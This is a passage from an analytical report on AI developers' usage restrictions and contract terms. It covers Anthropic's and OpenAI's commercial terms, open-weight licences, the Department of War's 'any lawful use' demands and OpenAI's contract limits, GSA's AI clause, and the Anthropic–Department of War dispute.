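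If the lead in Epoch's index changed every seven weeks, the median interval, it would change three or four times during a six-month transition. A customer that takes this long to switch has little reason to switch to whichever model is currently best. It will care more about whether a developer is likely to stay near the top for years and whether its terms are likely to change. It may object to a restriction it could accept today, because it can't leave quickly if the developer adds another.

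### Restrictions as a reason to switch

These studies record how customers respond to prices, new releases and technical qualities such as speed. None isolates refusals or usage limits as a reason for changing models. The court record doesn't provide that evidence either. It shows that one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, but the partner did so after the government had turned against Anthropic, not because Claude had refused a request.

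A better test would need a developer to tighten or loosen a restriction without changing the model's price or capabilities. Researchers could then compare customers whose work the restriction affects with other customers. The comparison would still miss organisations that read the usage policy and never became customers.

Usage data can also fail to show that a firm is getting around a restriction. If a model refuses 5 percent of a firm's requests, the firm can send only those requests to another model. It would then look like the typical Azure firm with several models, which gives over 90 percent of its work to one of them. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation, and they are probably right about most firms, but their data can't rule out that some are avoiding refusals.

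In the earlier bargaining example, the customer lost 10 because of a restriction. If a second model could do the forbidden work 88 percent as well, the loss would fall to 1.2, plus whatever the second model costs to buy and set up. The customer would have little reason to leave its main developer or argue about the restriction. The developer would keep nearly all of its revenue, but the restriction would no longer prevent the forbidden work.

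This approach works only if the customer can separate the forbidden work from the rest and has another model available for it. A customer on a classified network with only one approved model has no such alternative. The approach also would not have satisfied the Department of War, which objected to such restrictions on principle.

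## Commercial contract texts: who may restrict, change or cut off a model

A business that buys access to an AI model at the published price accepts a standard contract. The developer writes the contract, can change parts of it while it is in force, and can suspend a customer that breaks the usage policy. The customer can usually leave but must pay its own switching costs.

### What the standard terms allow

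Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* still make its usage policy part of the contract, and OpenAI similarly requires customers to follow its policies. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to terms of service. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. In the table, OpenAI's terms on changing the service, suspension, termination and compensation come from the May 2025 edition of its services agreement, which a January 2026 edition has replaced.

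| Right | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a use | Anthropic, through its usage policy | OpenAI, through its usage policies |
| Change the policy | Anthropic, 30 days after posting the change, or at once if the law has changed | OpenAI, which published its latest changes 30 days ahead |
| Change or retire the model | Anthropic, which doesn't promise to keep any particular model available | OpenAI, but the customer may leave if the service becomes materially worse |
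| Monitor use | Anthropic, and the customer must answer reasonable requests for information | OpenAI |
| Suspend access | Anthropic, if it reasonably believes that the customer or a user is breaking the rules, and on several other grounds | OpenAI, if the customer breaks the rules, the law requires it, or there is a security emergency |
| End the contract | Either side for any reason, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice | Either side, mainly if the other leaves a serious breach uncorrected for 30 days |
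| Grant exceptions | Anthropic, for approved applicants and some governments | OpenAI, case by case |
| Compensate the customer | Usually no more than 12 months of fees, and nothing for a suspension | Usually no more than 12 months of payments |

The two companies differ most in how the contract can end. Anthropic can give 30 days' notice and drop a customer that has done nothing wrong. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI generally had to wait until the fixed term ended. The term also bound the customer, who owed the rest of any minimum spending commitment if the contract ended early, unless the customer ended it for cause.

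Thirty days is a short time for a customer that has built a model into many of its products. The Department of War, which has its own contracts, gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

A supplier can suspend access without notice. Anthropic promises only "reasonable efforts" to notify the customer in writing and accepts no liability for the consequences. It can also suspend access if serving the customer becomes illegal or much more expensive. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI also promised reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but it could skip the warning where necessary.

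A customer that thinks Anthropic has treated it unfairly must first spend up to 45 days trying to settle informally, and can then go to arbitration. It can ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime. Even if the customer wins, the contract rules out compensation for lost profits or for the cost of buying a substitute, so the customer bears the entire cost of switching, whoever was at fault. These terms would do little to protect the newspaper Klein and colleagues describe, which could not go without its press for even a short time.

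Google has similar rules for its own models. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids, among other things, illegal activities and content that facilitates violent extremism or self-harm. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) describes how Google enforces the policy on its cloud platform. Software looks for suspicious prompts, which Google may store for up to 30 days. Authorised employees may read flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain. Google may suspend or terminate access if the customer doesn't fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

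### Changes during the contract

OpenAI published its latest policy changes on 21 October 2026, and they took effect on 20 November. One change extended a rule against automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review to cover "high-stakes actions", including transactions and submissions. A company whose software files insurance claims automatically could have complied with the old rule but not the new one, and would have had a month to redesign its product.

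The customer has more protection if OpenAI makes the service itself worse. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers of any update that materially reduced what the service could do. A customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, and had to give 30 days' notice if it did. The January 2026 edition, as quoted by ConductAtlas, keeps these deadlines.

Five business days is very little time to test an updated model on real work, let alone to test a rival. It is also unclear whether the right covers safety restrictions. If an update makes the model refuse requests about infectious diseases, a vaccine company would call that a material reduction, while OpenAI could reply that the model works as well as before for permitted uses. The 2025 agreement also didn't say whether a customer that left for this reason was leaving "for cause", so the customer might still have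 owed its minimum commitment.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a further set of rules for particular products, override the customer's main agreement wherever the two conflict. OpenAI updated them at least four times between June and November 2026, going by the date on the latest edition and ConductAtlas' log of earlier changes. A customer that negotiates a favourable clause in the main agreement therefore also needs one that stops the service terms from overriding it.

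### How restrictions pass down the supply chain

Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone who sends Claude a prompt, including people who reach it through a cloud company, a reseller or another firm's product. It often has no contract with those people, so it holds the companies in between responsible for what these users do.

Suppose a software firm builds Claude into a product for 500 hospitals, and one hospital uses it for something Anthropic's policy forbids. Under its terms, Anthropic may suspend the firm, which would cut off the other 499 hospitals too. If a third party sues over the forbidden use, the firm must also defend Anthropic and pay the judgment, and the usual cap on liability doesn't apply. The firm therefore has a strong reason to police its customers, and perhaps to forbid more than Anthropic does. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, OpenAI could first ask a firm to suspend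 only the account of the user who broke the rules.

A restriction can be harder to enforce when a model is sold through another company, because the developer can't see how customers use it. Under terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for customers buying Claude through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI models, Anthropic's policy still applied. But Anthropic received only usage data, such as the volume of requests, and not the prompts or the answers. Request volume alone can't show what a customer is using Claude for. Google monitors for violations of its own policies, which may not forbid everything that Anthropic's does.

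Copies of a developer's rules can also go out of date along the supply chain. Databricks, a data platform, posted a copy of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) in its documentation. The copy has the older, narrower rule about high-stakes decisions, so anyone relying on it would miss the broader rule that replaced it.

A company that uses Claude through Google Cloud has to follow both Anthropic's usage policy and Google Cloud's acceptable use policy. ConductAtlas notes that Google can remove content or disable access if the customer or its end users violate Google's policy. Where the two policies differ, the customer has to obey the stricter one, and an exception from Anthropic doesn't bind Google. Either company can also interrupt the service. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend customers if one of its suppliers cuts Anthropic off.

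Developers can control who supplies their models to others. Anthropic forbids customers to resell its services without approval. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any "model-access intermediary", meaning a service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Companies that only build a model into their own product don't need approval. The rule appears to cover marketplaces such as OpenRouter, so OpenAI could use it to make switching suppliers harder, or to keep out intermediaries that hide who is using the model.

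### Exceptions and negotiated terms

Some customers can get a restriction loosened without negotiating their own contract. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved applicants access with adjusted safeguards. A small security firm can apply if its legitimate work keeps triggering the filters. Google Cloud lets customers ask to opt out of prompt logging for abuse monitoring.

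OpenAI grants particular partners exceptions after considering their identity, intended use, safeguards and commitments. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. For government customers, Anthropic also considers how independent and democratic the oversight of the agency is, and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic. In March 2026, Anthropic limited this policy to models at its AI Safety Level 2, which excludes models it has placed at a higher level because of their risks.

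A customer granted an exception to a safety restriction may lose some legal protection. OpenAI promises to defend business customers if someone claims that the model's output infringes a copyright, but under its service terms this promise doesn't apply to customers who disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A customer with permission to turn off a filter should therefore check whether it is still protected.

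Larger changes usually go into an order form, which records what a particular customer is buying. In a January 2026 copy of xAI's enterprise agreement, the standard text prevails over the order form unless the form expressly says otherwise. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow only testing and evaluation unless Google permits more in an order form or elsewhere in writing. Anthropic's published prices apply unless the parties agree otherwise, and the two sides can change any other term by signing an amendment.

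A customer might also negotiate to keep the usage policy in force when the contract began. A 2024 agreement between OpenAI and US federal buyers, sold through the reseller Carahsoft, refers to OpenAI's policies "as in effect as of" the agreement's effective date. On its own, this wording would protect the buyer from later restrictions, although another clause could allow updates.

Companies usually keep negotiated contracts secret, so there is little public evidence of how often large customers get longer notice, extra assurances about safety testing, or help with moving to another supplier. The published forms show which terms are open to negotiation, but not which customers get them or what those customers pay.

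### Licences for open-weight models

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024, requires users to follow an acceptable use policy that forbids military applications, among other things. If a user breaks the licence, Meta can end it, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta cannot delete the user's copy.

Even if the developer learns of a forbidden use, it has to identify the user, prove the breach, and persuade a court with jurisdiction over the user to order them to stop. The user can keep running the model throughout. Winning damages could also be hard, because a developer that gives its model away loses no sales when someone misuses it.

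Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. If it doesn't, the model's licence works only as a contract, and someone who got the model from a third party may never have agreed to it.

Who has to go to court over a dispute depends on whether the developer hosts the model or releases its weights. If Anthropic suspends a customer by mistake, the customer has to bring a case to get its access back, and goes without the model in the meantime. Meta has to bring the case when a Llama user breaks the licence, and the user still has the model while it proceeds. The developer that hosts its model would therefore have much more control, even if both developers prohibited the same uses.

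OpenAI's service terms cover an arrangement in between, in which customers install some of OpenAI's software on their own systems. Customers may not modify the software or pass it on, and must delete it when the contract ends. OpenAI can't easily check the deletion, but the terms allow the software to be used only with OpenAI's services, so a leftover copy may be of little use once OpenAI cuts off access.

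### Vendor power or the cost of negotiating

Suspension clauses are common even in markets where customers have plenty of alternatives. ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension and Termination* reports such clauses on 277 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or 79 percent. These one-sided contracts are therefore not proof that AI developers have more bargaining power than their customers.

Negotiation also costs money, and may not be worth the expense for a small contract. Suppose a customer needs six months to replace a model, and there is a 5 percent chance that the developer will end the contract with one month's notice. If that happened, the customer would be without a model for five months. If each month without a model costs it $2 million, a longer notice period is worth $500,000 to it (5 percent of $10 million), which easily pays for a lawyer. If each month costs it $2,000, the longer notice is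 worth only $500, and both sides save money by using the standard form.

A developer with thousands of customers also needs to be able to change its rules quickly. If it discovered a new way to misuse its model, it couldn't wait for every customer to sign an amendment. One compromise is to write separate standard terms for a class of customers with similar needs, as Anthropic has done for schools.

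The cost of negotiating explains why customers get the same contract, but not why that contract favours the developer. Anthropic could give every customer 90 days' notice instead of 30 without negotiating with any of them. It may have kept the shorter period because it has bargaining power, because it wants to be able to drop a dangerous customer quickly, or because few customers read the terms closely enough to choose a rival because of them. If few customers read the terms that closely, even strong competition on price and quality would do little to improve the contracts.

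Customers who read the terms may find that rival companies have similar rules. The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI's policy on professional advice mirrors changes Anthropic had announced a few months earlier. Both emphasise human oversight in fields such as law and health care, so a customer that dislikes this rule gains little by switching between the two. The companies face similar legal risks, so the similarity doesn't show that they are using market power together. Baker Donelson links the changes to new state laws, including a California law on AI-generated messages to patients.

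Larger customers probably get better terms, but both explanations predict this too, since these customers have more to gain from negotiating and the developer has more to lose if they leave. A better test would compare customers of the same size, some with a good alternative model and some without. If developers offer better terms to those with an alternative, bargaining power matters. If the terms are the same, the cost of negotiating is the more likely explanation.

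Changes over time could also show whether developers loosen their terms as rival models catch up, but OpenAI's clauses on cutting off access don't show a clear trend. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* allowed it to suspend a customer to prevent any "credible risk of harm or liability". The 2025 agreement replaced this with the narrower ground of a security emergency. But ConductAtlas' machine-written summary of the 2026 edition again lists preventing harm as a ground for suspension, and OpenAI's current usage policies reserve the right to withhold access to protect its service, its users "or anyone else".

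## United States government contract texts: "any lawful use" and its limits

Developers write the standard contracts that businesses accept, but in 2026 two US government buyers tried to set the terms themselves. The Department of War demanded "any lawful use" of the AI models it buys, and several developers agreed, although OpenAI's contract also contains some limits. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, proposed much the same term in March and withdrew it in June after vendors objected.

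### The January memorandum

In the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted models free of usage policies that restrict lawful military work.

An "any lawful use" clause gives the Department permission to use a model for any lawful purpose, but it doesn't ensure that the model will answer. A developer could sign the clause and still deliver a model trained to refuse questions about targeting. To get answers, the Department would have to choose a model that refuses less or pay a developer to build one.

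Hegseth didn't define "lawful" or name anyone to settle disputed cases, so the Department's own lawyers will usually decide.

The memorandum should also make it easier for the Department to replace a developer. Program managers must insist on modular systems, documented well enough for another company to connect a new component without the original contractor's help. But Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Only a supplier that already has clearance could meet that deadline, and updating so often makes the Department depend on its developers to keep delivering new models.

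Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from a statute. If a contract's limits refer to the Department's own policies, the Department may therefore be able to relax those policies without asking the vendor.

### Limits that refer to existing rules

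In July 2025 the Department signed prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Department then wanted to use the companies' models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions, and OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026.

OpenAI published extracts from its contract the next day. The extracts let the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes" but also set limits. The two sides added the limit on domestic surveillance on 2 March.

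| Subject | What the contract rules out | Who can change the rules it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Directing weapons independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Congress for the law, the Department for its policy |
| High-stakes decisions | Taking decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Congress for the law, the Department for its policy |
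| Private information | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Congress for the statutes, the president for an executive order, the Department for its directives |
| Domestic law enforcement | Anything not permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts police work by the military, or by other laws | Congress |
| Domestic surveillance | Intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | Congress, if "applicable laws" determine what the clause covers |

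The February limits add little to what other rules already forbid. For example, if Department policy doesn't require human control over a certain drone, the weapons clause doesn't either. But because of the clause, a breach of the policy would also be a breach of contract, and OpenAI could object to it.

The contract cites the Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that a later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, requires the secretary of war to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year.

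OpenAI claims that changes to laws and policies won't affect its limits, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". In the published extracts, though, only the weapons directive has a date that identifies a particular version. The weapons clause refers only to "Department policy". Tillipman points out that outsiders would need the full contract to assess how the "as they exist today" wording would work.

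Suppose the old directive requires human control over a type of drone and the new one doesn't. If the freeze holds, the Department may not let OpenAI's model direct that drone, even though the law and its own policy now allow it, so the Department would have accepted less than "any lawful use". If the freeze fails, the limit disappears as soon as the Department rewrites its policy.

According to Tillipman, the main difference between Anthropic's approach and OpenAI's is who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits based on rules that the government interprets. She thinks the Department preferred OpenAI's approach because it removed the risk that a vendor would disable a model during an operation.

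### The March amendment

OpenAI negotiated its agreement in a few days and announced it hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees (almost 500, according to Townhall) signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Users organised a boycott that helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. Altman admitted that the deal had been "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

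On 2 March he announced new contract language. Tillipman attributes the change to this backlash rather than to any legal review. In terms of the bargaining models, staff and users had given OpenAI more to lose by allowing unrestricted use. The Department could agree without giving up much, since by OpenAI's account it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

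Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence extends the ban to tracking or monitoring people with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, explains that the original contract mentioned only "private information", which left the Department free to use personal data bought from brokers.

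The rule on purchased data is probably the amendment's most valuable part, because it may forbid something the law allows. US agencies have bought such data without a warrant and maintained that this was legal. However, the amendment begins with "consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman finds it unclear whether these words limit the prohibition or only reinforce it. If they limit it, the Department could argue that it may monitor people with purchased data whenever the law permits. The amendment's second sentence makes that argument harder, because it records the Department's understanding that the clause prohibits such monitoring.

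The word "intentionally" also leaves room for dispute. Suppose an analyst asks the model to find a foreign smuggling network in a million purchased phone records, and the answer includes the daily movements of 200 Americans. The Department could say it was looking for foreigners, so any surveillance of Americans was unintentional, but it would still have the information. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable side effects or sets rules for handling them. The published extracts do neither.

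OpenAI also announced that the Department's intelligence agencies would not use its services. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, listed the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency among those excluded, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said that serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

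If the exclusion is binding, it gives OpenAI unusually strong control, because the agencies need OpenAI's signature before they can start. Under the surveillance clause, by contrast, OpenAI has to discover a breach and then object. But the exclusion isn't in the new contract language OpenAI published. OpenAI says the Department "affirmed" it, and The Intercept (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. Mulligan told one critic that she didn't feel "obligated to share contract language". She added that she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards, so the exclusion may not last.

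### Safeguards and "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI relies heavily on its right to run and update its own safety stack, but it hasn't published a clause that grants this right. The 27 February contract has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely before releasing it to The Intercept. That section might protect OpenAI's discretion, restrict it, or deal with something else.

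The Department also wanted fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Under this version, OpenAI would supply "OpenAI Mission Models", which would be designed for national security work and have "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI and the Department both deny that they agreed to this. OpenAI's account is that the Department proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Department took it out. There are some reasons for doubt:

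- The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received bore a draft mark.
- A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.
- On 6 February both sides signed a paper indicating that OpenAI agreed to a contract version with the same number, P00003.

The denials are probably accurate about the phrase itself, because the final contract could easily disprove them if it were ever published. They don't reveal what replaced the phrase. The February contract kept the heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted the text beneath it.

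Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could have a narrower meaning. Prioritising targets for drone strikes is ordinary work for an air force, but the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help with it. A model could answer such questions and still refuse to help with illegal surveillance. This narrower meaning would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that it doesn't supply "guardrails off" models.

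If OpenAI's account is right, the episode also shows that a developer could reject one of the Department's demands and still get the contract. OpenAI was in a good position to refuse because the Department was about to lose Anthropic.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google's agreement lets the Department use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story on Hiru News. Google also reportedly promised to adjust its filters on request. Together, these give the Department more control than OpenAI's published terms do. xAI also has a deal for classified work, but its terms are unpublished. OpenAI had asked the Department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but there is no public evidence that Google or xAI received the March language on surveillance.

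On 1 May the Department announced agreements to run more companies' technology on its classified networks. DW counted seven: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists an eighth, Oracle. The Department's press statement described the permitted use as "lawful operational use", but the contracts may be worded differently.

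The Department presented this variety of vendors as protection against lock-in. It does help, but not all eight suppliers could replace Claude. NVIDIA is mainly a chip company, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle largely provide cloud services for running other companies' models. If the Department fell out with OpenAI, it could probably get a comparable model only from Google, xAI and perhaps Reflection.

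The 2025 prototype contracts also gave developers influence as advisers. All four companies agreed to advise the Department on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated exercises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and plans. OpenAI's February contract also places its engineers with the military, including in combatant commands. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these roles could increase a developer's real authority, because officials often follow the advice of people who understand the system. An engineer on site may also notice a forbidden use that the company couldn't detect from outside.

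But Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close cooperation "casts some doubt on the supposed contractual limits". A company whose engineers help a command meet its goals may become less willing to object to the command's methods.

The Intercept found a section on oversight only in OpenAI's documents. This is weak evidence that the other companies have none, since the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

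### The civilian clause

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause (552.239-7001) issued on 6 March, would have given civilian agencies much the same rights. It granted the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended, and prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

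An irrevocable licence would have taken away a vendor's usual power to suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy, and the clause overrode any conflicting vendor policy. Vendors would also have had trouble detecting violations, because their staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident.

The ban on refusals had a large exception, because it didn't require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor would probably have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own policy, but not to remove a refusal that it had trained into the model. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that the draft didn't define "discretionary policies" and that vendors can't easily separate out safeguards that are part of a model's training. An agency and a vendor could also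 have agreed to revise the licence for a particular order, so a vendor with enough leverage might have negotiated its restrictions back in.

GSA published a new draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The government's licence now covered only the purposes of the contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. An agency would presumably get the commercial model with its ordinary refusals.

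GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The final clause still appears to omit the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. Neither provision is among the changes since June described in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* or the main changes listed in Mondaq (2026). Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the government gets "a license to use the LLM" but doesn't give the licence's scope.

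| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope of the contract | Apparently no return to "any lawful purpose" |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden | No ban | Apparently no ban |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
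| Vendor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, without a cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

The final clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service, including click-through terms, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But it does so only where the two conflict. If the clause no longer grants every lawful use, a usage policy that forbids some lawful uses doesn't necessarily conflict with it and could still apply, depending on the contract's purpose.

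The government can use its own benchmarks to test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The June draft required vendors to "ensure" that their models followed "Unbiased AI Principles", so a vendor could have been in breach if its model refused to discuss a political subject. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to keep records of government questions that their models declined to answer. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective. But the government no longer has to identify a performance problem before suspending a model, so it can still suspend one whose refusals it dislikes.

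Agencies also get more warning of changes than most commercial customers do. A contractor must give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a model. If the developer is retiring the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must use its best efforts to provide access to the successor. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards, makes its answers more biased or degrades its performance. A new refusal would fall under the seven-day rule only if it counted as degraded performance.

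These duties apply even to an integrator that doesn't control the underlying model. The integrator can meet them only if its contract with the developer entitles it to the necessary information.

Under the final clause, if an agency ends a $2 million order because the vendor broke the contract, the vendor owes at most $500,000 for decommissioning, meaning the cost of taking the system out of service. The March draft applied this liability specifically to vendors that broke the rules against bias, and it set no maximum, so a vendor would have found it hard to judge what a disputed refusal might cost. The cap limits that risk but still makes the vendor pay part of the cost of leaving, which commercial customers usually pay themselves.

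GSA may have given way because vendors could respond together. It had asked for public comments, and US antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby the government jointly. The Department of War negotiated with developers privately and one at a time, so each had to worry that a rival would accept the terms it refused. GSA also had less reason to insist. Most civilian agencies rarely want to do anything a usage policy forbids, and vendors had many other objections to the March draft, including its ban on foreign components.

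The final clause could change again. GSA issued it as a deviation from its usual regulations, which let the agency act before completing a formal rulemaking. GSA can revise the clause during that rulemaking or rescind it. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts.

### How the type of contract changes the remedies

A promise in a government contract protects the vendor less if the vendor can't do anything when the government breaks it. What the vendor can do depends on the type of contract.

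Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard terms. The government can end such a contract "for convenience", without showing that the contractor did anything wrong, and it can order changes to the work. In return, the contractor gets some protection, including a formal claims process under the Contract Disputes Act. But Tillipman explains that contractors typically have to keep performing during a dispute and the remedy is usually money.

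Money is a poor remedy for breaking a safety restriction. Suppose a developer learns that an agency is using its model to track protesters, which the contract forbids, but the agency's contracting officer denies that this is a breach. The developer has to keep supplying the model and submit a claim, which may take years to resolve. Even if it wins, its damages may be small, because the agency paid for every request. The harm fell on the protesters, who aren't parties to the contract.

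The Department can instead use an "other transaction", a type of agreement that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and is common for prototypes. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to it, so the parties can copy the ordinary dispute rules, write their own or include none. This flexibility makes bargaining power more important. A developer in a strong position could get the right to suspend access as soon as it suspects a breach, which an ordinary contract would rarely give it, while one in a weak position could end up with less protection than the standard rules provide.

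Anthropic's 2025 prototype agreement was an other transaction. OpenAI hasn't said what type of agreement its February one is, but The Intercept's documents show that it amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, so it is probably an other transaction too.

OpenAI says that "as with any contract", it could terminate if the government violated the terms. That right can't be assumed in ordinary federal contracts, where a contractor that stops work during a dispute risks being in breach itself. Under an "other transaction" agreement, it depends on whether OpenAI negotiated the right. Tillipman adds that termination comes too late, because the forbidden use has already happened. Termination is also drastic, since it ends every permitted use along with the forbidden one.

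The government can end a contract much more easily than the developer can. NSPM-11 directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, either for convenience or for default (a failure by the contractor). Termination for default is worse for the company because it can count against the company in later bids and make it liable for the cost of a replacement. A developer with a sound legal argument for a restriction may therefore still give in to protect its other government business.

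### Contracts and legislation

Tillipman calls the current system "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. A contract binds only its signatories, who can amend it without public debate. OpenAI's most important limits changed within days, and the public learned of the change from a chief executive's social media post. The government interprets the law these limits refer to, and in practice the vendor can object only afterwards. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide such questions.

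She also sees a contradiction in the administration's policy. The administration is removing many standard requirements from the Federal Acquisition Regulation to speed up purchasing. That leaves more to the terms of each deal, just as those terms have to settle questions that procurement law was never meant to answer.

The case for contracts is mainly that they are quick and can be specific. OpenAI and the Department took about three days to address a gap on purchased data that a legislature might take years to close. A contract can set different limits for a chatbot that drafts memos and a system that proposes targets. It can also go further than the law, as the rule on purchased data may. A clause that works badly is also easier to correct. GSA replaced its first draft after three months, whereas a badly written statute could stay in force for years.

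Hegseth's concern for speed gives the government another reason to prefer contracts. If models improve every few months, a statute that names particular techniques or tests could soon become outdated, and it would restrict the US military without restricting its adversaries.

These are good reasons to leave the details to contracts, but weaker ones for leaving the basic limits to them. The parties can loosen a contractual limit as quickly as they tightened it, possibly without telling anyone. The limit also protects the public only if the vendor will risk its business to enforce it. A law would apply to the Department whichever developer it used.

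Government lawyers would still be the first to interpret a new surveillance statute, perhaps in secret. But Congress could require reports and create independent oversight, and people harmed by a violation could sometimes sue. Under a contract, usually only the vendor can complain, and it may stay silent to keep its customer.

Some critics of military AI also oppose leaving limits to developers. Khlaaf worries that private companies influence decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Hegseth objected to Anthropic's restrictions on similar grounds, but he and Khlaaf want very different outcomes, since Khlaaf is worried about models with too few safeguards.

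Congress would need to know what the existing contracts allow before deciding what to add. By 2 July 2026, the Department had reached agreements with eight companies for its classified networks but had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails", according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) of that date.

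## The court record: Anthropic against the Department of War

Negotiations over safety restrictions usually stay private, but Anthropic's talks with the Department of War became part of the court record when Anthropic sued in March 2026. The record contains emails, contract terms and an undisputed account of the meeting at which Hegseth threatened the company. Within four days, the government called Anthropic easy to replace, considered forcing it to supply Claude, and declared it a risk to national security.

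### From a special policy to an ultimatum

The Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, under a usage policy Anthropic had written for government work. That September it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later petition to the D.C. Circuit (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The Department planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and the new term would also have covered its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

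From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Anthropic's stated reasons. The company didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought that AI had made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

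These objections are partly technical, and the Department could have addressed them with tests or by waiting for a better model. But Anthropic also raised an objection that no test or discount could resolve when it told the court that dropping the two restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

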